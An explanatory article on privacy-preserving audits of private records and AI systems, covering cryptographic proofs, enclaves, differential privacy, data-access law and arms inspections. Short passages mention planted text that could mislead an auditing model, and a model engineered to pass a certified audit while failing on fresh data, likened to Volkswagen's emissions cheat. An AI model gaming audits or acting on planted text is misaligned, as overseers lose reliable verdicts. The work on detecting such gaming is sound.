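# Auditing private data with AI models without exposing the data

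## What does it mean to audit private data without exposing it?

Auditing private data without exposing it means giving an outside party a trustworthy answer to one question about a set of records while the records stay with whoever holds them. This is useful when someone has a legitimate question but no right, or no safe way, to read the material that would answer it. A regulator may want to know something about medical files, an investor about a company's source code, or an arms inspector about the inside of a weapons plant. Institutions have long sent in an intermediary whom both sides trust. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have looked for ways to do without the intermediary. More recently, researchers have proposed that a language model read the records inside sealed hardware and answer yes or no, after which its operators would delete the model.

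### A hospital and a regulator

A hypothetical hospital holds the records of 200,000 patients and runs an AI triage system that uses what the hospital knows about each patient to set how urgently staff should see them. A regulator asks whether the system has ever lowered a patient's priority because of HIV status. The hospital is the data holder and the regulator is the questioner. The patients have the most to lose but have no say in the audit. The regulator's question is narrow, meaning that both sides agree in advance on a short list of permitted answers, here yes, no and unsure.

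The regulator could demand the files, which might settle the matter but would expose 200,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with the complaint. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces the harm to two problems. The copy problem is that the hospital loses technical control of a record once it hands over a copy, and only law and social sanction can then restrain the recipient, after the fact. The bundling problem is that the relevant fact comes attached to irrelevant ones. A doorman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to enter, but a date of birth cut out of a driver's licence proves nothing, so the customer shows the whole card. Similarly, to judge whether the triage system lowered a patient's priority because of HIV, a reader also needs the patient's symptoms, age and other illnesses, since any of these might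 justify the low priority.

The regulator could instead take the hospital's word, but a hospital whose system discriminated has every reason to issue the same denial as one whose system did not, so the denial carries almost no information. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes current auditing as a binary choice between full disclosure and "trust-me" assertions of this kind. Sending the regulator a selection of files helps little, because the regulator can't tell whether the hospital altered them first. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the edit problem.

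Rowstron's binary is slightly too strict, because there is an old third option. The two sides can appoint a third party who sees everything and whom both trust to reveal only the agreed result. For example, a medical auditor under a duty of confidence could read the hospital's files and report one word. But someone must then oversee the auditor, who has read the patients' files and knows more than the regulator ever would have. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

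### The dog and the bag

Ben Garfinkel, who later co-authored the structured transparency paper, gave an example in a 2018 talk on surveillance at Effective Altruism Global. A police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything else in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer can search the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is idealised and never errs, the officer learns only the fact that matters for security.

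Real dogs make mistakes, and every false bark leads to a search of an innocent person's bag. Garfinkel therefore argued that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates anyone's privacy. He also pointed out that the dog makes the search accountable. The owner can see that a dog inspected the bag, and everybody nearby can hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily invent a bark. This accountability is much harder to reproduce with computers, because a regulator cannot directly observe a server's result the way bystanders can hear a bark.

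Garfinkel argued that software could nevertheless play the dog's part by screening data that people would otherwise read. If the same unknown person robs three banks, for example, the police may want to know whose phone was near all three. The traditional method is to collect the records of three cell towers, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for names that appear in all three sets. Garfinkel cited a 2014 paper that showed how to extract only those names, perhaps one or two, without collecting everyone else's records. He thought the same approach might help states verify arms agreements, where inspections can reveal details of weapons systems.

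Trask and colleagues call the general idea structured transparency, a name that Eric Drexler, a researcher on emerging technologies, suggested to them. A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. Secret ballots are an ancient example, because the public learns the count but not how any individual voted. The definition doesn't require the rules to be good, and Trask and colleagues concede that a malevolent company could satisfy strict privacy rules and still use what it learned to manipulate its users. The techniques don't choose the rules, so in the hospital case someone must first decide that the regulator may ask about HIV and triage but may not have a list of HIV-positive patients.

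Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* breaks such rules into parts that a designer can combine. A query budget caps the number of questions, which limits the damage an abusive questioner can do. A query filter allows some questions and blocks others. A time window opens records for a set period, or delays access until the information has lost its tactical value. The regulator might get twenty questions, none of which may name a patient, about triage decisions from the past year. Without such limits, a questioner could ask enough questions to work out what the private data contains. Drexler's best precedent, which involved no software, is the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other inspect missile sites, with limits on how often and how they did so. His design for domestic security, in which AI systems search rich data inside a secure boundary and report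 only specific threats, remains a sketch, and he lists complexity, reliability and trust as difficulties that grow with scale.

### Computing together without showing the inputs

Several tools that could enforce such rules are much older than the name. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. To follow his solution, suppose Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers between 1 and 10.

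1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with Alice's public key, subtracts *j* − 1 from the result and sends her what is left.
2. Alice decrypts that number and the nine numbers that follow it. The result in position *j* is Bob's *x*, but all ten look random to her, so she cannot tell which one it is.
3. She divides all ten by a prime number and keeps the remainders, which stops Bob from testing them against her public key. She leaves the first *i* remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
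4. Bob looks at position *j*. If he finds the remainder of his own *x* there, unaltered, then *j* is no greater than *i* and Alice is at least as rich as he is. If the number is one too high, he is richer. He tells Alice which.

More generally, multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. Suppose the regulator holds a confidential list of people who complained, and the hospital holds its triage log. The two could compute how many of the complainants the system had demoted without either seeing the other's document. Yao stated that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if it had a different input. If the hospital entered a doctored log, the computation would still run correctly, but its result would be based on the doctored log.

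### Proving a claim and fixing the records

A zero-knowledge proof fits a different situation, in which the hospital already knows the answer and wants to convince the regulator of it. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines it as a proof that conveys nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Here, that means the regulator could have produced everything it sees in the exchange by itself, given only that the claim is true. This must hold even if the regulator breaks the rules to try to learn more.

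They show why that last demand matters with an exchange that convinces the questioner but may leak information. The prover claims that a number lacks a certain mathematical property. The questioner secretly flips a coin to choose between two ways of preparing a test number, then asks the prover which way was used. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If it is false, the two kinds of test number look identical and the prover has to guess, so the chance of answering correctly twenty rounds in a row is about one in a million. An honest questioner learns nothing else, but a dishonest one can submit a number of his own choosing and learn a fact about it that he may have had no practical way to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a proof without this leak that could replace a trusted person who vouches for a fact.

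The hospital would struggle to state its claim exactly enough for a zero-knowledge proof. "The system never lowered a priority because of HIV status" is not exact enough, so the hospital might instead prove that, for every record, changing only the HIV field does not change the priority. That proof could be valid and still miss discrimination if the software ignored the field and inferred HIV status from a prescription for antiretroviral drugs. Rowstron's case for using a language model starts from this limitation, arguing that zero-knowledge proofs suit precise algebraic constraints but work badly for properties that take judgement to recognise.

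The hospital might also swap the records between questions, so a claim about "every" record might not refer to the same set each time. A commitment prevents this. It is a short value that the hospital publishes before the audit, usually a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the data by a standard formula). If anyone later alters a single entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the hospital mixes in a random value when computing the hash, outsiders have no practical way to work out the records from it. A commitment does not guarantee that the records are true or complete, because the hospital could delete awkward entries before committing to the rest.

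The three cryptographic tools work well together. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies them to secret surveillance orders in US courts. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove in zero knowledge that their conduct was consistent, and use multi-party computation to produce totals for the public.

### Sealing the computer

The hardware approach lets a program read the records in the ordinary way but is designed to keep everyone else out. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The hospital could run an auditing program in an enclave on its own server, and if the hardware works as intended, its administrators could not tamper with the program.

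The regulator still needs a reason to believe that the right program is running. Remote attestation provides one by having the hardware sign a statement that contains the hash of the exact code in the enclave, with a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. In Rowstron's design, the statement also includes a public key that the program has just generated inside the enclave, so the regulator can open a private connection and be sure it leads only to that program. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't establish whether the code's judgments are sound or whether the hospital gave it honest records. Rowstron's experiments emulated both the enclave and the attestation because the test machine's processor lacked the necessary feature, so they provide evidence about the auditing procedure but little about the hardware.

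### Limiting what the answer gives away

Everything so far governs who sees the records and the computation. The answer itself can still betray a patient. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on that risk by adding randomness to answers. Take two versions of the hospital's data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one patient's record. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

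Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can make any given answer at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. If the true number of suspicious demotions were 340, the hospital might release 352, and nobody could tell from that figure whether a particular patient was among them.

NIST, the American standards agency, lists the US Census Bureau and large technology firms among the users of differential privacy. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations judge vendors' promises, such as the promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database.

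Differential privacy is poorly suited to the regulator's question because it is designed to hide the influence of any single case. The regulator asked whether the system had *ever* demoted a patient because of HIV, and one case would make the answer yes. At ε = 0.1, the hospital would be almost as likely to answer yes if its files contained no such patient as if they contained one. The regulator would have to ask about a pattern instead and accept a weaker finding.

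### Two meanings of auditing AI systems

An AI system can be either the thing audited or the auditor. Bluemke and colleagues discuss the first case. They want outside researchers to be able to test a company's model without receiving a copy of it, and they cite an international project to let civil-society researchers examine the recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft. In Rowstron's work, an AI model is the auditor. It acts as a trusted third party, reading private material and answering questions about it. In his experiments, this material was the source code behind 21 published computer science papers. The hospital case involves both roles, since one AI model audits an AI triage system by reading its records.

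### What has to hold

Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy means that whoever processes the records cannot read them. Output privacy means that whoever receives the answer cannot infer the records from it. Input verification establishes where the records came from, and output verification establishes that the computation ran as agreed. Flow governance determines who may change the rules.

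The hospital and the regulator must first choose whether to have an institution read the data, use a cryptographic proof that needs no reader, or have an AI model read it. If they choose the model, the audit is private and its verdict believable only if six conditions hold, and any one of them can fail even when the others hold.

1. The verdict, and any series of verdicts, gives away little about individual patients.
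2. The hardware keeps the hospital's staff and other outsiders away from the auditing model, and reports truthfully which code is running.
3. The model reaches the right verdict, even if someone has planted text in the files to mislead it.
4. The model read the hospital's real records, and all of them.
5. No usable copy of the model, or of what it read, survives the audit.
6. Someone can check or contest the verdict later, even though nobody can put another question to the auditor that gave it.

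## How do institutions answer questions about records they do not release?

Institutions mostly answer questions about unreleased records by relying on people and written rules, plus some fairly simple software. Some bring an outsider into a controlled room and check whatever leaves it. Others have the outsider submit a question and return only the result, and a few admit inspectors who can look for themselves. These arrangements differ in who chooses the question, who sees the raw data and who can block the answer. The power to block matters most in an audit, because the party under investigation may have good reason to block the answer.

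### Research rooms

The US government lets outside researchers work on confidential official statistics in its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes the process. A researcher with "special sworn status" enters a building without electronics and analyses the data on a secure computer. She gives her code to an analyst at the centre and leaves without her results. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends her the output.

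Staff at a secure data room review outputs because a result can identify someone even if nobody copies a record. Suppose a hospital ran such a room and a researcher tabulated its HIV-positive patients by age and postcode. If one cell contained only one person, an 83-year-old woman, her neighbours could recognise her and learn that she has HIV, so a checker would remove the cell or ask for wider age bands. Health-data services also review outputs from their secure environments, which researchers often use by remote login instead of visiting.

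Having the data holder's staff review findings before release works well when the data holder has no stake in the answer. A statistics office loses nothing if a researcher finds that wages fell in Ohio, so its staff can concentrate on privacy. But if the hospital's staff reviewed the regulator's findings about HIV and triage, they could withhold an embarrassing table and cite patient confidentiality, and the regulator would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine.

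The rooms have practical drawbacks too. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, they restrict the kinds of research people can do, expose researchers to legal liability, and make the work hard for other teams to repeat. Finding a neutral party to run the room is also hard. OpenMined's guide gives the example of an audit that combines a hospital's data with a bank's. An intermediary that understands both health care and banking probably works in one of those industries, and so may have a conflict of interest.

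### Sending the question to the data

OpenMined's free software, PySyft, lets people send a request remotely instead of visiting in person. A guide to the software demonstrates it on a log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an early language model.

1. The owner of the data sets up a server and loads two versions of the log. One is real. The other is a mock version with the same size and columns but invented values.
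2. The auditor opens an account, downloads the mock log and writes a program to answer the question. In the demonstration, the program scores GPT-2's replies for toxicity.
3. The auditor submits the program with a description of the project. The request covers one run on one named dataset.
4. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock log and may ask for changes.
5. If the owner is willing, it runs the program on the real log, looks at the result and releases it.
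6. The auditor downloads the result, having never seen the real log.

PySyft's main attraction is flexibility, because an auditor can propose any question that a program can answer. A company could instead build an interface with a fixed menu of questions, but its engineers would then have to extend the menu whenever a researcher wanted to ask something new.

However, the owner can reject the code, or run it and withhold the result. The owner has a legitimate reason to review the result before releasing it, since it might contain private data, but this review also lets the owner suppress a bad toxicity score. The auditor must also trust that the log is genuine. OpenMined acknowledges this weakness in its simplest setup and proposes more elaborate setups that would make tampering harder.

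### The pilots at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

PySyft's best-documented trial came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched it after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and live-streamed the attack. In 2022 the coalition started its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which focused particularly on how outsiders could study recommendation algorithms. The initiative's first project installed PySyft at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, gave four external researchers access, and ended in November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, a UK government case study in a collection on AI assurance.

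LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed during one session. OpenDP, the project that provided the differential privacy software, reports that LinkedIn insisted on differentially private queries and set the privacy budgets itself. A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss across a series of answers, and each query uses some of it. The researchers worked remotely, three from the United States and one from Britain.

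Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, report that technology, finance and legal posts appeared on LinkedIn two to three times as often as those industries' share of US employment would predict. They treat this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. The comparison doesn't establish that, because lawyers and programmers may use LinkedIn more than bus drivers do. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would need to compare the posts it showed people with the posts it could have shown them.

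The Dailymotion study was closer to an audit. Its dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the researchers proposed to test whether the site favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. OpenMined adds that the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread attention more evenly. None of these findings concerns the extremist material that prompted the Christchurch Call.

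The pilot also showed how hard it is to study data that one cannot see. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller than the real data and followed a bell curve with few outliers, whereas the real data had long tails and many outliers. Wagh and colleagues write that the researchers could not have run successful queries without the mock data, but that it sometimes misled them. The researchers had to make repeated requests to learn what the real data looked like. Under a privacy budget, an auditor may use up part of the budget just finding out which question to ask.

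Most accounts of the pilot's success come from people close to OpenMined. The technical report has four authors, and Wagh and colleagues' paper lists all four as OpenMined researchers. They may not have worked there in 2023, and the connection doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by an independent team would be better evidence.

In a later trial, the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, wanted to test a model from the AI company Anthropic without revealing its test questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private. OpenMined put a model and a set of questions in an enclave that would run only code both sides had approved. The test itself took under two hours. Beers and Toner note that both sides used public stand-ins, GPT-2 and an open set of biology questions, so the trial tested the procedure without putting real secrets at risk. They also expect the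 largest models to require significant engineering work.

The UK government's case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Even if that is right, a company can still refuse without a legitimate reason. Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment so far, the data's owner could approve or deny each question. Dailymotion chose to let researchers ask about suggestive videos, but a platform with a worse algorithm might have declined.

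OpenMined's more recent work speeds up approval but leaves the decision with the data holder. In the network that Wagh and colleagues propose, a data holder can let a language model screen requests against a written policy. One of their example policies blocks personal information in the output and requires at least 100 participants. The data holder still writes the policy, so a company could instruct the model to reject any question about discrimination. Beers and Toner instead want legislation to compel companies to cooperate with important research, and they cite an American bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet the projects.

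### Access by law in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already contains a power of this kind. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. There are about 25 designated services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Bruns's notes from a September 2026 conference. They now include ChatGPT, which the EU counts as a search engine.

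Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers data that platforms keep private. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must meet conditions that include commercial independence and adequate data security. The research must also help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. If the regulator is satisfied, it declares the applicant a "vetted researcher" and sends the platform a formal request on the researcher's behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most of these requests because most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

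The platform loses its veto, but according to the law firm Matheson it can still appeal against the request, ask for amendments and enter mediation. Once access begins, the regulator monitors the researcher and can withdraw access at any time. The regulator in the platform's home country also determines how the researcher gets access, under European Commission rules, so it could require something like a research room for sensitive data.

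This power has produced little so far. It took full effect only in October 2025, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Some time after the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, Matheson reported that it had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data.

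The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one of the first applications, which failed. The applicants requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot that examined the new procedure in detail. On 19 February 2026, the regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, it said they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or given enough information about their commercial independence. A regulator can therefore block a question just as a company can, although it has less reason to fear the answer.

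A regulator should probably still decide who gets access, rather than a platform. Article 40(12), which covers data already visible to the public, leaves platforms to vet researchers themselves. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. Privacy can hardly explain so many refusals, since Marsh and Seiling note that X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month. X is only one platform, and an unusually combative one, but its record suggests that an audited party may refuse most requests when it controls access.

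X promised researchers better access to its data only after outside pressure. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over data access, and in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to open its public data to a group studying the Hungarian elections. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the Commission accepted X's promises of free access and fairer vetting on 15 July. He warns that researchers will learn whether X keeps those promises only by applying again. A tracker of earlier applications to X had recorded no researcher receiving direct access.

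### Inspectors

One method is to send inspectors to see the material in person. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari uses this case to introduce data from Uppsala University on arms-control inspections.

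The data covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance with agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 31 agreements in *Who Watches?*, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so in 53 per cent, and an institution supplied the inspectors in the rest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that mutual inspection is manageable for two states but hard to coordinate among hundreds, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

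Institutions also ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, in which inspectors follow up a suspected violation, although they ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. However, 13 is a small number of cases, and the figures don't measure whether inspectors caught anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

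Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments inspect AI laboratories directly in the near term and build an international inspectorate later. Their evidence from two-party inspections supports the first step only weakly. The United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors at the other's plant, so each had a reason to treat its visitors well. AI companies and hospitals cannot inspect the government in return.

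AI companies have recently offered to admit something like resident inspectors. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In early October the pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by results. Their value will depend partly on whether the evaluators can read internal records without asking permission each time and publish findings the company dislikes. If the company controls both access and publication, it will have much the same veto that Dailymotion had.

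### What a human can notice, and remember

The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who sees the raw data | Who can block the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research data centre | The researcher, subject to review | Sworn researchers and the centre's staff | The centre's staff |
| PySyft platform pilots | The researcher, if the platform agrees | The platform | The platform |
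| Article 40(4) | The researcher, within the law's list of purposes | The vetted researcher, in whatever form the regulator sets | The regulator, or the platform if its appeal succeeds |
| Inspection between two states | The states, when they negotiate the treaty | The other state's inspectors, within agreed limits | The host can obstruct a visit but cannot edit the inspectors' report |

The best argument for a human inspector is that people notice things they were not looking for. A program that compares the priorities given to patients with and without HIV will return only that comparison. Someone who reads the same files might notice that patients who needed an interpreter waited longest, or that nurses routinely overrode the triage system at night. OpenMined itself says outside audits are valuable partly because outsiders raise problems that insiders missed. But PySyft makes this harder,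 because the outsider has to think of a problem before writing code to check for it.

Some inspections also require judgement. Chemical weapons inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, and the result rarely depends on the owner's intentions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. That judgement is difficult to write into a program in advance.

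The drawback is that inspectors remember what they see. The hospital can cancel an inspector's password but can't make her forget that her neighbour has HIV. OpenMined considers confidentiality agreements almost impossible to enforce. An inspector with wider access is more likely to notice something unexpected, but she also learns more about patients who have nothing to do with the complaint.

The labour market makes this worse for AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Anyone who understands a company's models well enough to inspect them could probably get a job with a competitor, and would take what they had learned with them. A company that expects this will try to limit what inspectors see, as the superpowers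 did at Votkinsk, where American inspectors monitored the gate.

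## What can cryptography prove when nobody reads the data?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital show a regulator that it ran an agreed computation correctly, without an outside inspector who would read the data and remember it. The hospital can still refuse to answer, but it can't alter the answer, because it must prove that the answer came from that computation. Someone must first write the regulator's question as arithmetic.

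### Turning a claim into arithmetic

These proofs start from an arithmetic circuit, which is a list of additions and multiplications that together carry out a computation. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the claim as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

Here *C* is the circuit, *x* is what both sides know, *w* is what only the prover knows, and *y* is the public result. In the hospital's case, *x* would include the commitment to the records, *w* would be the records and the triage system's internal weights, and *y* would be the verdict. The circuit also recomputes the commitment from *w*, so the hospital can't use different records.

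Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, lay the computation out as a grid of numbers and attach rules to the rows. Suppose the triage system simply adds up points, with 5 for trouble breathing, 2 for being over 65 and a secret number for HIV. A patient's row would hold three fields, three weights and a score *z*, under the rule

*z* − (*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃) = 0.

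To test whether HIV status affects the score, the circuit scores each patient twice, with the HIV field set to 0 and then to 1, and requires the scores to match. If the secret weight on HIV status is 0, a 70-year-old with trouble breathing gets 7 points both times. If the weight is −3, the scores are 7 and 4, and the hospital cannot produce a valid proof.

Neural networks need more than sums and products. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For ReLU, a lookup table lists every permitted input with its output, and each input-output pair in the grid must appear in the table. The circuit works only with whole numbers, so the software multiplies fractions by a fixed factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.25 becomes 250. A larger factor preserves more accuracy but needs larger tables, which make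 the proof slower.

The hospital's software encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them, and the regulator checks their values at a few random points. Checking every row would expose the records and take as much work as the hospital did. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. Proof systems typically choose from more than 10⁷⁰ points, so a false grid has almost no chance of passing even if *d* is in the millions. Random masking prevents the checked values from revealing anything about the records. Many systems derive the random points from a hash, so the regulator needn't be online and anyone can check the proof later.

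### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these methods to build ZkAudit, which lets a company prove facts about a model and its training data while keeping both secret. For example, a photographer might want to know whether a company trained an image classifier on her work.

1. The company publishes a commitment to every item in its training data.
2. A public source of random bits sets the order in which the company trains on the items. This stops the company from choosing an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
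3. For each batch of data, the company proves that it ran the model and updated the weights correctly.
4. The company publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The photographer proposes an audit function, such as a test of whether any training image closely resembles hers.
6. The company runs the function on the committed data and publishes the answer with another proof. If the function uses the model's weights, the proof also recomputes their hash, so the company can't substitute a cleaner model.

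The company still has to agree to step 6, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it might refuse a function that printed its training data. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, does not protect against poisoned training data, and does not prove that the committed data are the real data.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. ZkAudit barely reduced accuracy. On photographs of 23 skin diseases, the classifier scored 38.5 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent under ordinary training. For the full-size classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

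Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several ZkAudit audits from cloud-computing prices. Checking whether the recommender had suppressed a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on how precise the answer had to be. A copyright audit of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. Testing how recommendations would change under different inputs or settings cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice. They point out that this last figure is 0.07 per cent of the average cost of a financial audit at an S&P 500 company. The comparison favours ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers a whole company and this one answered one question about a small recommender.

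### Test data that neither side can choose

ZkAudit can prove how a company made a model, but a regulator may care more about how the model treats people. Testing that requires someone to choose test cases. If the company knows them in advance, it can build a model that behaves well only on those cases. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to detect laboratory emissions tests and change their performance.

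A model can pass a cryptographic audit and still perform badly on new data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could engineer the training data so that a model was certifiably over 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as designed, but it proved only the model's accuracy on the audit data.

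Letting the regulator choose the cases after the company has committed to its model would solve that problem but create another. A hostile regulator could pick strange cases that an honest model would fail, and a corrupt one could pass its choices to a favoured company in advance. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, therefore combine commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties who distrust each other to produce a random number. In the hospital's case, a basic version would work like this:

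1. The hospital commits to its triage model.
2. It picks a random number and commits to that as well.
3. The regulator announces a random number of its own.
4. The hospital reveals its number, and the two sides combine both numbers into a seed. A public program uses the seed to generate the test cases.
5. The hospital runs the committed model on the cases and proves the result.

The seed is random as long as one side chose its number at random, so neither side can control the test alone. The hospital could still quit at step 4 if it disliked the cases it was about to get, so the rules should count quitting there as a failed audit.

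Masserova and colleagues tested AudiFair on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 3, run on 10,000 samples with 10 features each, generating the proof took 42 seconds and checking it took 2 seconds. Each sample passes through up to 300 yes-or-no branches, so the proof covers up to 3 million branches in total. This is encouraging for the hospital, because a triage system that works from coded fields could plausibly use this kind of model.

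AudiFair certifies a model before anyone uses it, but the patients who arrive later may differ from the test cases. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead proposes certifying fairness on the real queries a system receives. This would catch a change in the patients or a dishonest provider, but the audit would have to continue for as long as the system ran and would involve its users, which Masserova and colleagues count as a drawback. *FairZK* (2025) assesses the model against aggregate statistics about the population rather than individual test cases, so its result is only as relevant as those statistics.

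Answering the regulator's original question requires fewer of these techniques, because the question concerns past decisions and a circuit can cover all 200,000 records. The regulator would need random test cases to learn how the system will treat the next patient.

### What proofs cost now

Proofs about language models take far more computation than proofs about small decision trees. The figures below come from different machines and measure different tasks, so they indicate scale but are not a ranking of the systems.

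| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image, full-size MobileNet v2 | 47.5–328 s | About 10 ms |
| AudiFair | Fairness over 10,000 samples, 100 small trees | 42 s | 2 s |
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One run on 512 tokens, models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
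| zkLLMPoT | The same, with 13 billion parameters | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the zkLLM figures, compares zkLLM with a much faster scheme that takes milliseconds. That scheme relies on assumptions about how models behave internally rather than on standard cryptography, as zkLLM does. Its proofs also include some of the model's weights and internal values, so it is poorly suited to a secret model that reads patients' files.

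The *zkLLMPoT* figures, from October 2026, are the newest. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed individual operations on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so they have not shown that a complete proof for a real model would take that long. The company must also spend 138 to 206 seconds committing to the weights of one of the smaller models, although it can reuse that commitment in later audits.

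zkLLMPoT saves time by not proving the training at all. The company commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test text, and the company proves the model's score on it. The score could be a fairness measure, such as the gap in the model's errors between two groups. Proving the training itself remains far more expensive. By Liang and colleagues' account, an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a network with only 10 million parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise calls proofs of training substantially harder than proofs about a single run.

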